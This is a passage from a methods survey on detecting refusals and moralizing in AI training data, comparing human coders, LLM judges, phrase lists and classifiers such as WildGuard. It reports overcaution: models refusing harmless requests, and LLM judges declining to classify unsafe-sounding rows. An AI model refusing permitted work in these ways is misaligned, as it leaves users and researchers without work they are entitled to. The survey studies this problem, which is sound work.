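High agreement means that people can apply a codebook consistently, not that the codebook captures the concept. Glass and Miron's two coders agreed on 96.7% of rows, with a kappa of 0.93, which is very high for this kind of coding. If their codebook had counted "The passage does not say" as compliance, the coders might have agreed just as well, but many of the labels would have been reversed.

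A team can raise agreement by making its definition worse. Nakamura and colleagues point out that rules that leave more to the reader's judgement are more valid but less reliable. If a codebook defined moralizing as any sentence containing the word "ethical", coders would agree almost perfectly, but the labels would be poor.

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), two automatic labellers disagreed because they applied different concepts. Young gave language models questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, then took the cases in which a model switched to that answer and measured how often its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. One labeller searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and sent the remaining cases to a panel of language models. The other, an LLM judge, assessed whether the hint was a reason for the answer. On 2,034 cases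 with flattering or deferential hints, the first labeller found an acknowledgement in 97.3% and the judge in 53.9%, with a kappa of 0.06. The first labeller alone found one in 883 cases, and the judge alone in two.

Random errors would have gone in both directions. The search found mentions, while the judge applied a stricter criterion. Phrase lists for refusals have the same problem. The low kappa doesn't show which labeller is right. To settle that, somebody has to decide what "acknowledge" should mean.

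Agreement also tends to fall when a label requires more interpretation. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) developed a way for models to refuse dangerous requests while offering psychological support. To choose an LLM judge, they had a doctoral student in psychology and a student of business informatics independently rate 50 answers.

| What the annotators rated | Scale | Kappa |
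|---|---|---|
| Whether the response refuses | Yes/no | 0.85 |
| Whether it points to outside help | Yes/no | 0.89 |
| How well it uses a recognisable psychological strategy | 1–5 | 0.20 |
| How well it fits the user's situation | 1–5 | 0.29 |

The drop from 0.85 to 0.20 exaggerates the difference, because ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. For the last two criteria, the selected judge gave exactly the same score as a human annotator on 36–50% of answers, but came within one point on 70–90%. A weighted kappa, or an alpha that accounts for the distances between scores, would have allowed a fairer comparison.

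The sample is also small. The same judge disagreed with one annotator about refusal on only one of 50 answers, which reduced kappa to 0.79 because nearly all the answers were refusals. Still, the two annotators probably had different ideas of psychological grounding. Barmina and colleagues call the criterion inherently subjective because it covers several schools of psychology. On average, the judge scored answers 0.94 points higher than the psychology student did and 0.56 points higher than the other annotator did.

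Von Recum and colleagues found lower agreement on reasons for refusing, and Becker and colleagues found lower agreement on moralizing. Both results fit the pattern. A builder who wants labels for both refusals and moralizing should expect the moralizing labels to be less consistent, and should measure agreement for each separately.

Some of this disagreement is avoidable. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement, both among people and between people and language models. They also found that people and models tended to disagree about the same texts, which suggests that the texts or the rules were ambiguous. If most disputes about moralizing concern safety warnings, for example, writing a better rule for warnings will help more than replacing the coders.

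### Threats to human reference labels

In small projects, the person who builds a filter often also writes the codebook and labels the rows. Glass and Miron's first author defined the codebook, wrote the judge's prompt and labelled all 450 rows. He did not see the judge's votes while labelling, but his labels and the judge's votes both reflected his idea of noncompliance. The second coder used the same codebook, and Glass and Miron acknowledge that the coders' agreement shows only that people can apply it consistently. A stronger check would be to have someone else write a codebook from a short description of the concept and see which labels change.

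Nakamura and colleagues' study has a related problem because its three human coders were also its authors, and they wrote the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, a language model, before asking language models to apply them. Codebooks written with a model's help may be unusually easy for other models to follow. The main results held when the researchers repeated the analysis with the original, more detailed codebooks from three papers.

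Another source of false agreement is labels that a model has already filled in, such as the GPT-4o suggestions that von Recum and colleagues' coders corrected. Pre-filling saves time, but a tired reviewer will often accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves. Perron and colleagues' reviewer likewise judged whether the model's positive labels were correct, and kappa was between 0.94 and 1.00 for five of the seven drug categories. To look for drug problems that the model had missed, they searched 100 records it had marked as free of them for drug-related keywords before the human review. Both the model and the keyword search could have missed a problem described in unexpected words. At least some of the reference labels for a filter should come from people who have read the whole row and seen no suggested label.

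Perron and colleagues also relied on a single reviewer, as many dataset builders do. A single coder's labels don't show which rows were slips and which were hard to judge. If there is no money for a second coder, the first can relabel a sample some weeks later, which will catch slips and unstable judgements but not a consistent misreading of the codebook.

A yes/no label can also hide a disagreement about definitions. Glass and Miron's rules count a partly fulfilled request as compliance. Barmina and colleagues ran XSTest, which pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe. They sorted responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, then counted partial refusals as refusals. Coders could apply either rule consistently, but a model that gives many half-answers would have a low refusal rate under the first and a high rate under the second.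 It is safer to have coders label partial compliance separately and calculate the filter's precision and recall with it counted each way. If the results barely change, the choice of rule does not matter much for that dataset.

### When a language model can replace a coder

Language models are much cheaper than human coders, and on many tasks they now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers label 100 texts from each of their 14 studies. All but one older, weaker model matched the students about as often as the students matched each other, and more often than the crowd workers did. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a careful person and a good model disagree, there is no reason to assume the person is right.

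This is a strong argument against treating every human label as the truth. But a builder still needs human labels for a new task, to check whether a particular model applies a particular codebook as intended. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several statistical tests for this.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each human coder in turn. The test needs at least three coders and usually 50–100 rows. With coders A, B and C, the model is first compared with A. On each row, the model succeeds if it matches B and C at least as well as A does, and A succeeds if A matches them at least as well as the model does. The model beats A if its success rate is significantly higher than A's success rate minus an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers and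 0.2 for experts. They repeat the comparison for B and C, correcting for multiple tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half the coders. If only one expert is available, a variant of the test measures whether the model matches the expert better than non-experts do.

When some labels are rare, a model can pass the basic version of the test without ever using them. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which 89% of summaries received the top score for consistency, so a model that always gave the top score would pass. In a sample with 2% refusals, a model that never used the label "refusal" would trail a good coder by about two percentage points, well within the test's allowance. Calderon and colleagues propose a correction that gives more weight to rows with rare labels, and anyone testing a refusal coder should use it.

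The Statistical Turing Test, also from 2025, checks whether agreement stays about the same when a model replaces a person, so a model can fail by improving agreement. Both tests require the same people to label every row, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws a random sample of rows and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and calculates alpha with and without the replacement. It repeats this many times to estimate the uncertainty. The model passes if the test rules out, at the 5% level, a fall in alpha of 0.1 × (1 − human alpha) or more. For example, if the human alpha is 0.76, the limit is 0.024.

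Using alpha makes it much harder for a model to pass by always giving the common label. Suppose three coders agree perfectly on a large sample with 2% refusals, so that alpha is 1. Replacing one of them with a model that never assigns the label "refusal" would reduce alpha to 0.49, and the model would fail. The test can still pass a poor model if the human coders barely agree, because the permitted loss grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that guessed at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 before running the test. An alpha of 0.2 is still very low for reference labels, and passing at that level would only show that the model is no worse than coders who agree little with one another.

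Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. Success depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passing on one of the hate-speech datasets. The test also did well on a set of images with known correct labels, where eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

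About 100 items were often enough in these experiments, but a random sample of 100 rows with 2% refusals contains about two refusals. A builder needs either a much larger sample or one with extra refusals, and Omar and colleagues note that yes/no labels need more items anyway. All such tests compare the model with human labels, so if the coders and the model both overlook silent substitutions, the model can still pass. A filter that also overlooks them will then appear to have better recall than it does.

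Once a model has passed, people can spend their time on the difficult rows. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models label the data and sending the rows they disagree on to human coders, since people often disagree on these rows too. The coders should also get a random sample of the rows on which the models agreed, because checking only the disagreements would miss any error that all the models share.

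## Phrase lists for refusals and moralizing

A phrase list is the easiest refusal filter to write, but the rows it flags also depend on how the program matches the phrases. Two people can run the same list over the same dataset and get different counts because their programs handle capital letters, apostrophes or line breaks differently.

### How the search works

The first step in writing a filter is choosing which text to search. A row of instruction-tuning data has a request and a response, and it may also have a system message (the developer's standing instructions), earlier turns of the conversation, or a reasoning trace that the model wrote before answering. Refusals occur in the model's turns, so a filter that searches the whole row will also flag rows in which the user writes something like "I'm sorry, I forgot to attach the file". A filter that checks only the start of a response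 may check the reasoning trace instead of the answer.

The program then normalizes the text, converting it to a standard form so that trivial differences don't matter. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, converted responses to lowercase and removed any spaces or line breaks at the start. Without the lowercase conversion, the entry "i cannot" would not match "I cannot". Removing spaces and line breaks still leaves any opening quotation mark or the asterisks that make text bold, and either can make a search that checks only the start of a response miss a refusal.

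Apostrophes cause a similar problem because the straight and curly versions are different characters. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models what should be done in situations involving Americans or North Koreans with mental health conditions. Their filter flagged 91 of 360 responses as refusals when it treated both apostrophes alike, but 71 when it matched only the straight one. The 20 it missed were all replies to prompts about North Koreans. Missing them would have cut the ratio of the North Korean refusal rate to the American one from 1.76 to 1.15, hiding most of the disparity the study was about.

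A plain string search ignores word boundaries, so the entry "I'm an" matches "I'm angry" and "I'm anxious". Splitting the text into words first can introduce other errors. Kashif and colleagues also ran HurtLex, a dictionary of hateful words, on refusals. Their program split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is a HurtLex entry, so the dictionary flagged all 154 confirmed refusals as hateful. Without that entry, it flagged about a quarter of them.

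The filter can look for a phrase either just at the start of a response or anywhere in it. The table shows how a filter with the entries "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm sorry" would treat five responses, the first of which has a curly apostrophe.

| Response | Refusal? | Exact text, start only | Normalized, start only | Normalized, anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can’t help with that. | Yes | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
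| Unfortunately, I cannot share that. | Yes | Missed | Missed | Flagged |
| That would be illegal, and I'd urge you to drop it. | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| I'm sorry to hear your cat is ill. A vet can check for… | No | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| The villain smiled. "I'm sorry, I can't let you leave." | No | Retained | Retained | Flagged |

Searching only the start of a response usually gives fewer wrong flags. In another set of 360 responses, Kashif and colleagues' filter flagged 67, and a check by hand confirmed 63 as refusals. None of the four wrong flags was on a response that opened with a listed phrase. All the refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1, which words them in much the same way each time. The wording would vary more in a dataset with answers from many models.

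Searching only the start of a response misses refusals that begin politely. In an example from *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a user asks a modified Llama 2 how to cut the heads off fish they are cooking. The response opens with "I'm happy to help you with your question!" and then argues against doing it, without explaining how. This kind of search can also flag answers that aren't refusals. The list in *No for Some, Yes for Others* includes "no,", which in a general training set would flag a correct answer such as "No, the capital of Australia is Canberra."

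The last choice is how many matches to require. If a listed phrase turns up by chance about once in every 10,000 words of ordinary prose, a search of the whole response will wrongly flag about 5% of 500-word answers and 18% of 2,000-word answers. Requiring two matches reduces those figures to about 0.1% and 2%. That works well for long web pages, but it would miss many short refusals, such as "I can't help with that", which contain only one match.

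Some filters use regular expressions, which describe patterns instead of fixed strings. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which studies models that refuse to help people defend computer systems, looked for "I can't" followed by "help", "assist" or "provide", which avoids flagging "I can't believe it's Friday". Patterns are easy to get wrong, however. The appendix prints this one without brackets around the three verbs. If run exactly as printed, it would flag any response containing "provide", but the printed version may just be shorthand.

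### From jailbreak scoring to training data

Many current lists descend from one that Andy Zou and colleagues published in July 2023 with an automated method for producing jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. As a quick check for refusal, they searched each response for thirteen stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if none appeared.

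A short list works fairly well for scoring jailbreaks because the requests are all harmful, refusals are common, and the responses are short and formulaic, as Glass and Miron point out. Refusals are much rarer in training data, which lowers precision even if the false-positive rate stays the same. That rate probably rises too, because the answers cover every subject. For example, a restaurant review may say "I cannot recommend it highly enough". Two later studies that Glass and Miron cite found the list unreliable even for scoring jailbreaks.

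Researchers nevertheless reused it widely, often unchanged. Glass and Miron describe this kind of matching as the default tool for finding refusals in a whole corpus. On OpenOrca, switching lists changed the count by a factor of five, from 29,163 rows with Zou and colleagues' list to 146,450 with a list from XSTest.

Other papers added entries. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) followed Zou and colleagues with a list that includes "As an", "I do not" and "It is not". "As an" is presumably meant to catch "As an AI", but it also matches "As an example". *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) has a longer list with "illegal", "unethical", "harmful" and "I must". "I must" would catch the polite fish response, which contains "I must inform you". In a general training set, "illegal" and "harmful" would also catch answers about illegal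 chess moves and harmful algae. Such entries wrongly flag fewer responses in a test made up of harmful requests, because it contains few ordinary answers.

Researchers also use these lists to describe training data. Kim and Kim searched 256 examples from a safety-tuning dataset for phrases on a list taken from a study of how models represent refusal internally. Most of the refusals they found opened with a stock phrase and then gave a reason. The search would have missed refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

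An audit that relies on a list can be circular for the same reason. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), on criminals' use of models without safety training, checked whether datasets matched their labels by searching 500 responses from each of ten datasets for 227 refusal phrases. The one dataset labelled as having had its refusals removed contained no matches, while seven ordinary datasets averaged 58. If the builder of the first dataset had used a similar list, a result of zero would show only that the original search had worked, and the dataset could still contain refusals that neither list could find.

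Lists also go out of date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, compared refusals from successive OpenAI and Anthropic models. More than 90% of refusals from models released in early 2024 contained an apology, but by early 2026 the figure was 0–4%. An entry such as "I'm sorry" would therefore match most of the older refusals and almost none of the newer ones. A builder who switched to answers from a newer model and kept the old list could easily mistake the drop in matches for a drop in refusals.

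A model's tone can also change how many of its answers a phrase list matches. The list in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* matched 633 answers to medical exam questions from the original Llama-70B, 50 from a version tuned to sound warm, and 710 from one tuned to sound cold. The counts alone do not show whether the warm model refused less often or just worded its refusals differently.

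### The WizardLM "unfiltered" dataset

The best-known phrase list for training data is slightly older than Zou and colleagues' list. In the spring of 2023, Eric Hartford, an independent developer, released a reduced version of the dataset used to tune WizardLM, an open model. The full dataset had 70,000 instructions paired with responses written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. *Uncensored Models* explains that models trained on ChatGPT's answers also learn when and how to refuse. Hartford wanted to remove "refusals and biased answers" and keep everything else. He adapted a script that someone else had written for the training data of Vicuna, another open model.

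In Hartford's example of a refusal from the dataset, the user asks for help hiding a spy's message in a list of quotations about success, and the assistant declines to help with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". Most people would call this a needless refusal, and a phrase list can find it easily. Biased answers are much harder to find because bias has no stock wording. A commenter on Hartford's post asked how he would identify them automatically.

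The resulting model's card describes the removed responses differently, as containing "alignment / moralizing". The dataset's name is also confusing, because the "unfiltered" file is the one Hartford filtered.

In *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* (May 2023), the programmer Simon Willison examined which rows had been removed. He fingerprinted every instruction in the two files and found 15,026 rows, or 21.5% of the dataset, whose fingerprint appeared only in the original. When he read random samples of ten, he soon found rows that looked like mistakes. In one, the user asked for the most frequent digit in "a given text" but had not supplied the text, and the model apologised and asked for it. Willison then found the filtering script, which searched for a long list of strings. The table gives some of the entries he quoted, with examples of ordinary text that each would match.

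| Entry | Probable target | What else it matches |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot assist" | Refusals | A draft reply for a user to send to a customer |
| "I'm sorry," | Refusals with an apology | Letters of apology, dialogue, requests for missing text |
| "I'm an", "I am an" | "I'm an AI language model" | "I am an experienced nurse" in a cover letter, "I'm angry" in a story |
| "my purpose" | "My purpose is to assist…" | A character's speech, a personal statement |
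| "respectful" | Lectures on polite behaviour | Tips for a respectful email, any text with "disrespectful" |
| "morally" | Moral judgements of the user | An essay on Kant, a review that calls a hero morally ambiguous |
| "prioritize ethical" | Advice to behave ethically | A business plan that says to prioritize ethical sourcing |

Some of the entries are redundant. The list contains both "I'm an" and "I'm an AI", but any text that matches the longer phrase also matches the shorter one. The longer entry was clearly meant to catch AI disclaimers, but the shorter one also matches people stating their profession, as in "I'm an engineer".

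The longer entry can also remove complete answers. One of Kashif and colleagues' experiments asked models how they would feel about living or working with certain people. Of the 297 responses that were not refusals, 36 opened with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answered. Questions about feelings prompt such disclaimers, so the share would be lower in most datasets.

Whether a filter should flag the request for missing text depends on what the filter targets. Von Recum and colleagues' taxonomy has a category for refusals caused by missing context, and Glass and Miron would count the response as noncompliance, so a filter for either class should flag it. But the response contains no moralizing, so deleting it would not remove an unwanted moral or political slant. It may even be worth keeping, since the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's open models, states that including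 some hedging and refusals in the tuning data improved factual accuracy without harming other results.

The filter's precision cannot be calculated from the 21.5% figure. That share is large compared with the 1.28% of OpenOrca that was unanimously labelled noncompliant, and most of OpenOrca's answers also came from GPT-3.5. But the WizardLM instructions are different, and some may have provoked many more refusals. Nobody appears to have published hand-coded labels for the removed rows. Both files were public, so a few people with a codebook could label a random sample of 300 removed rows and estimate the precision to within about six percentage points. They would have to label refusals and moralizing separately, because a filter could be fairly precise for refusals and very imprecise for moralizing.

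### Testing word lists for moral language

Phrase lists include entries such as "morally" and "respectful" on the assumption that moral words indicate moralizing. Social scientists have used word lists to measure moral language for years, and some have compared the results with human coding. Most of this work uses moral foundations theory, which divides moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A moral foundations dictionary assigns words to these categories, and a program counts the matches in a text. The word "deceive", for example, can count towards loyalty.

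*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined three dictionaries of moral words, with about 600, 2,000 and 3,200 words. The first two share only 281 words, less than half of the smaller one, and almost 90% of the words in the largest appear in neither of the others. The dictionaries also treat word forms inconsistently. One includes "deify" and "desecrated" but not "deified". Longer texts get more matches because they contain more words. One 140-word post on a forum about personal conflicts counted as concerning authority because it contained the word "refuse" once.

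Nguyen and colleagues then tested the dictionaries on tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had labelled. They measured the probability that a method ranks a random text containing a moral foundation above a random text without one, so guessing scores 0.5. A simple classifier trained on labelled texts scored 0.76–0.81, and a fine-tuned language model scored 0.83–0.85. The dictionaries scored lower than both. On a separate collection of everyday moral rules, the dictionaries were often barely better than guessing, although Nguyen and colleagues suspect that many of the human labels there were wrong.

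The choice of tool can change a study's conclusions. In posts about family and marriage, one of the dictionaries identified every moral foundation except fairness as prominent, while the language model identified only loyalty.

Even a dictionary that matched the human coders' labels perfectly in these tests could be poor at detecting moralizing, because the coders marked whether a text touched on care or fairness. A neutral report of a fraud trial touches on fairness without telling anyone how to behave.

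Becker and colleagues come closer to measuring a filter's validity because their coders judged whether each passage moralized. They expanded a list of 130 German words, such as "freedom" and "guilt", into a dictionary of 3,000 and used it to retrieve five-sentence passages from newspapers, debates and other sources. In the part of the collection that experts reviewed again, 45% of passages were moralizations. In the rest it was 18%, probably an undercount because nobody rechecked the passages marked as neutral. Used as a filter, the dictionary would therefore have flagged more passages that didn't moralize than passages that did. Its recall is unknown because nobody coded passages that contained none of the words.

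Requiring more matches helps up to a point. Among passages that most people and most language models classified the same way, 90% of the moralizations contained five or more moral words, compared with 25% of the neutral passages. Even if the rates from these easy cases held for assistant answers, and 2% of the answers moralized, a filter that required at least five moral words would have a precision of 7%.

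### Why moral words and moralizing come apart

People use words that name values for many purposes, including reporting, quoting and defining. Moralizing applies a value to somebody's conduct to tell them what they should do, and the reader often has to infer part of this from context. In the response about killing moles, the moralizing sentence was "Ask yourself whether a tidy lawn is worth an animal's life", which contains none of the entries Willison quoted. Another version of the fish response tells the cook that fish "should be treated with respect and care", which the entry "respectful" doesn't match. Adding "respect" to the list would catch this sentence, but also every answer that contains "with respect to".

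Language models also rely too much on vocabulary. Becker and colleagues found that models often labelled passages as moralizing because they contained words like "duty" or "responsibility", even when those words appeared in descriptions or quotations. The models labelled an average of 59% of 150 passages as moralizing, compared with 38% for the experts. However, models can read the user's request and check whether it invited a moral opinion.

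Research on assistants' own answers is more relevant, but none of it quite fits the task. For *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), annotators wrote 99,000 rules of thumb about what was right or wrong in chatbots' replies. These labels describe whether a reply is morally acceptable, and an acceptable reply can still lecture the user.

Li and colleagues coded something much closer to moralizing. They gave harmful requests to 16 models and labelled features of the responses that did not comply. A response has a negative stance if it presents the request as wrong, and it contains a normative suggestion if it proposes an alternative and implies that the alternative is morally better. A third feature is a general statement of moral principle. Two of the researchers independently coded 100 responses, and their average kappa across all the style features was 0.95. Kappa between GPT-5.5's labels and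 the agreed human labels was 0.79 for negative stance, 0.65 for statements of principle and 0.59 for normative suggestions. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 6 of the 20 normative suggestions that people had identified.

People can code moralizing in refusals consistently, and models do worse when the judgement is implicit. But Li and colleagues coded moralizing only in responses that did not comply, and a dataset builder also needs to find a single moralizing sentence in a long, otherwise helpful answer. No published filter for moralizing in training data appears to have been validated against human labels.

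### What phrase lists are good for

A laptop can search 70,000 responses for the phrases on a list in seconds, and anyone can read the list. Willison explained a puzzling deletion by opening one file. If a classifier had made the same mistake, he would have had only a score. He could also have corrected the list by deleting an entry, as Kashif and colleagues did when they removed "can" from HurtLex. Before deleting anything, a builder can count the matches for each entry and read twenty of them, which would probably be enough to show that "respectful" should be deleted.

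Phrase lists also give exactly reproducible results if the builder publishes the matching code along with the phrases. An LLM judge's results can vary between runs, as they did across the five passes of Glass and Miron's judge.

Another advantage of a string search is that it always returns a result. *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a study of how to reduce needless refusals, avoided using a language model to judge responses because the judge might refuse to deal with requests that sound harmful. This occasionally happens, as in Li and colleagues' study, where GPT-5.5 refused to classify about 0.5% of the responses.

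Lists work best on a narrow task, such as counting the stock refusals of one known model in response to harmful requests. Even there, Wang and colleagues supplemented their start-of-response list in their main experiments with WildGuard, which they used to judge whether responses fully complied with harmful requests. For more varied data, a list can serve as a first pass. *Think Before Refusal* searched responses for refusal phrases and then had people review them. Reviewers who read only the flagged responses can prevent good answers from being deleted, but they won't see refusals that the list missed.

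## Refusal detectors tested against human labels

Finding the refusals a detector misses requires labelling rows it did not flag. Glass and Miron did this for OpenOrca, using an LLM judge for the whole corpus and human coders for a sample, and then scored six published detectors against those labels. Other researchers have compared phrase lists, classifiers and judges on models' answers to test questions. The scores vary widely, and a phrase list can agree well with human labels in one study but find almost no refusals in another.

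### How classifiers and judges decide

A small refusal classifier learns from responses labelled as refusals or ordinary answers. It can recognise refusals whose wording is not on any keyword list, as long as they resemble its training examples. If those examples were mostly refusals of harmful requests, the classifier may well miss a response such as "The context does not provide an answer to the question."

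The moderation model WildGuard reads both the request and the response and answers a fixed set of questions about them. One line of its output is "Response refusal: yes" or "Response refusal: no", and another covers whether the response is harmful. Because WildGuard reads the request, it can detect when a response doesn't answer it, even if the response contains no apology. Its definition of a refusal comes from its training, so a builder with a different codebook can't simply give it new rules.

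An LLM judge takes its definition from a prompt, which the builder can rewrite, but two models may interpret the same prompt differently. Some judges also refuse the task. Xie and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to judge responses to unsafe requests, and its kappa with human labels was 0.39. When they asked it to reason step by step first, kappa fell to −0.51, because the model often reacted to the unsafe request and declined to give a verdict. To guard against this, Glass and Miron sensibly told their judge that the rows were ordinary examples and not a safety evaluation.

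### The COMPORCA labels

Glass and Miron's judge was LongCat-2.0, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Its prompt defined a refusal as a response that "declines to fulfill the request, in whole or in substantial part", and compliance as any attempt, even a wrong one. The judge gave its most likely label for each of the 4,233,923 rows on one pass. On four more passes, it sampled its answers with some randomness to test whether the labels were stable.

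| Passes that labelled the row noncompliant | Rows | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,011,762 | 94.75% |
| One to four | 168,157 | 3.97% |
| All five | 54,004 | 1.28% |

The five passes gave conflicting labels to more than half of the rows that at least one of them flagged. In about two thirds of those rows, only one pass differed from the other four.

The human coders labelled 150 rows from each line of the table. They agreed with the judge on 146 of the 150 rows that every pass had classified as compliant, and on 130 of the 150 that every pass had classified as noncompliant. These counts give the sample kappa of 0.84, which fell to 0.44 after reweighting.

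The coders marked 107 of the 150 contested rows as noncompliant, including 55% of the rows that only one pass had flagged. The judge's usual mistake on difficult rows was therefore to miss noncompliance. A majority vote didn't help, since it agreed with the coders on 82.4% of all 450 rows, compared with 83.3% for the single pass that used the judge's most likely label. But the five passes did identify the rows on which the judge was unreliable. Excluding those rows raised agreement to 92.0%, but it also excluded a lot of noncompliance. Glass and Miron therefore describe their noncompliance label as a subset of the corpus's noncompliance. The recall estimated from their data is only 30.4%, though that estimate depends on four rows.

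The second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had accepted most reports that a passage lacked the answer. It relabelled 12,000 rows, agreeing with LongCat on all 2,000 from the unanimously compliant class but on 19.5% of the 2,000 from the unanimously noncompliant class. It agreed with the human coders on 50.7% of the 450 rows they had labelled. Calling every row compliant would have matched them on 46.4%.

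The prompt may be partly responsible for DeepSeek's very poor figures as a judge. It omits the codebook's rule about "the passage does not say" and mentions only "deflections that withhold the requested content". A judge could reasonably decide that a truthful report about a passage withholds nothing. LongCat happened to apply the prompt in line with the codebook, while DeepSeek did not. Anyone reusing the prompt with another model should add the codebook's rules before concluding that the model is unsuitable.

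### Six detectors on one corpus

Glass and Miron ran two phrase lists, three small classifiers and WildGuard over the corpus. The table gives precision and recall against the judge's unanimous labels, then recall against the human labels.

| Detector | Rows flagged | Precision (judge) | Recall (judge) | Recall (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' phrase list | 29,163 | 12.6% | 6.3% | 4.1% |
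| XSTest phrase list | 146,450 | 7.1% | 15.9% | 5.4% |
| DistilRoBERTa-rejection | 15,640 | 14.8% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Do-Not-Answer Longformer | 3,918 | 26.0% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Minos-v1 | 60,495 | 21.5% | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| WildGuard | 378,318 | 19.5% | 96.8% | 94.1% |

Zou and colleagues' list misses 94% of the noncompliant rows, but noncompliance is a broader class than explicit refusal. If explicit refusals make up roughly 0.1% of OpenOrca, as Glass, Tucker and colleagues estimated, there are about 4,200 of them. A detector that found all of them and nothing else would have a recall of about 8% against the 54,004 noncompliant rows. The list found about 3,400 of those rows, so if the estimate is right, it may have found most of the explicit refusals. Recall for the three small classifiers is measured against the same broader class, so it may also understate how well they detect explicit refusals.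 Glass and Miron acknowledge that the lists target a narrower class and that earlier work was not wrong to use them.

Of the rows that Zou and colleagues' list flagged, 81% were rows that all five passes had called compliant. A narrower definition of refusal would not excuse these errors, since a full answer is not a refusal under any definition in use. Yet the list wrongly flagged only about 0.6% of the compliant rows. The Longformer classifier wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of them, but about three quarters of its flags were still wrong.

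WildGuard's measured precision of 19.5% is too low because the judge's labels are incomplete, but it can be roughly corrected from the published figures. WildGuard flagged 378,318 rows, of which about 52,000 were unanimously noncompliant, 110,000 were contested and 216,000 were unanimously compliant. The coders confirmed 86.7% of the unanimous noncompliance labels and called at least 55% of contested rows noncompliant at every vote count. If those shares hold for the rows that WildGuard flagged, at least 106,000 of its flags were right, which gives a precision of at least 28%.

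The true figure could be much higher. The coders found noncompliance in 4 of the 150 rows that the judge had unanimously passed, and WildGuard may have flagged many rows like those. Labelling a few hundred of the 216,000 rows that WildGuard flagged and the judge passed could largely settle the question.

The comparison with human labels also favours the judge, whose clear advantage is that far fewer of its flags are wrong than WildGuard's. Glass and Miron report that the judge's recall on human-labelled noncompliance is 97.0%, slightly above WildGuard's 94.1%. But they scored the judge only on the 300 rows where all five passes agreed, while WildGuard was also scored on the 150 contested ones, so it isn't clear that the judge finds more noncompliance.

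Removing noncompliant rows changes the dataset even when they are flagged correctly. Noncompliant responses in OpenOrca averaged 216 characters, compared with 504 for compliant ones, and their prompts were about 44% longer. In the part of the corpus built from reading-comprehension tasks, 2.06% of rows were noncompliant, compared with 0.14% in the chain-of-thought part, which teaches step-by-step reasoning. Removing noncompliant rows therefore removes short answers to long passages. Because these rows make up only 1.28% of the corpus, removing them lengthens the mean response by only about four characters. WildGuard flagged 8.9% of the corpus, so deleting its flagged rows could change the dataset much more.

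### Tests on models' answers

Detectors usually do better on answers to test questions than on OpenOrca. In an early comparison from 2024, Xie and colleagues collected 7,040 human labels for responses to unsafe requests, about 70% of them refusals, and tested detectors on 4,400 of these. Keyword matching had a kappa of 0.37 and WildGuard 0.61. GPT-4o, a general model, reached 0.79 with a plain prompt. Perspective API, which scores toxicity rather than refusal, reached 0.01.

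The best detectors in that study were models that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,640 of their own labels. A fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 0.81 and took about ten seconds to judge 440 responses. It had an advantage because the same six people labelled the training and test responses, and both sets answered the same 440 requests.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a later study, suggests that this advantage did not matter much. Quan and colleagues asked 32 models to design toxic proteins and had two people label 200 of the responses. The same fine-tuned Mistral judge agreed with those labels at a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.81 between the two people, even though the subject was far from most of its training examples. GPT-4o agreed more closely with the labels, at 0.88, but Quan and colleagues used the Mistral judge for their roughly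 20,000 responses because it was much cheaper.

They also tried a list of 31 phrases from HarmBench, a benchmark for jailbreaks. It had a precision of 93.0% and a recall of 56.4%, missing 41 of 94 refusals. Most of the missed responses declined indirectly. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested a phrase list on 50 responses to harmful instructions. The list wrongly flagged no responses but found only 9 of 25 refusals. A Llama safety model found 21 and wrongly flagged three other responses.

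Of the comparisons in this section, phrase matching did best in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), though WildGuard still did better. The study used the 450 prompts of XSTest, some harmless and some unsafe, and three of the researchers labelled each response. On the 401 responses where all three agreed, phrase matching had a kappa of 0.80 with the human labels and WildGuard had 0.93.

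| Responses tested | Phrase list, kappa | Other detectors, kappa |
|---|---|---|
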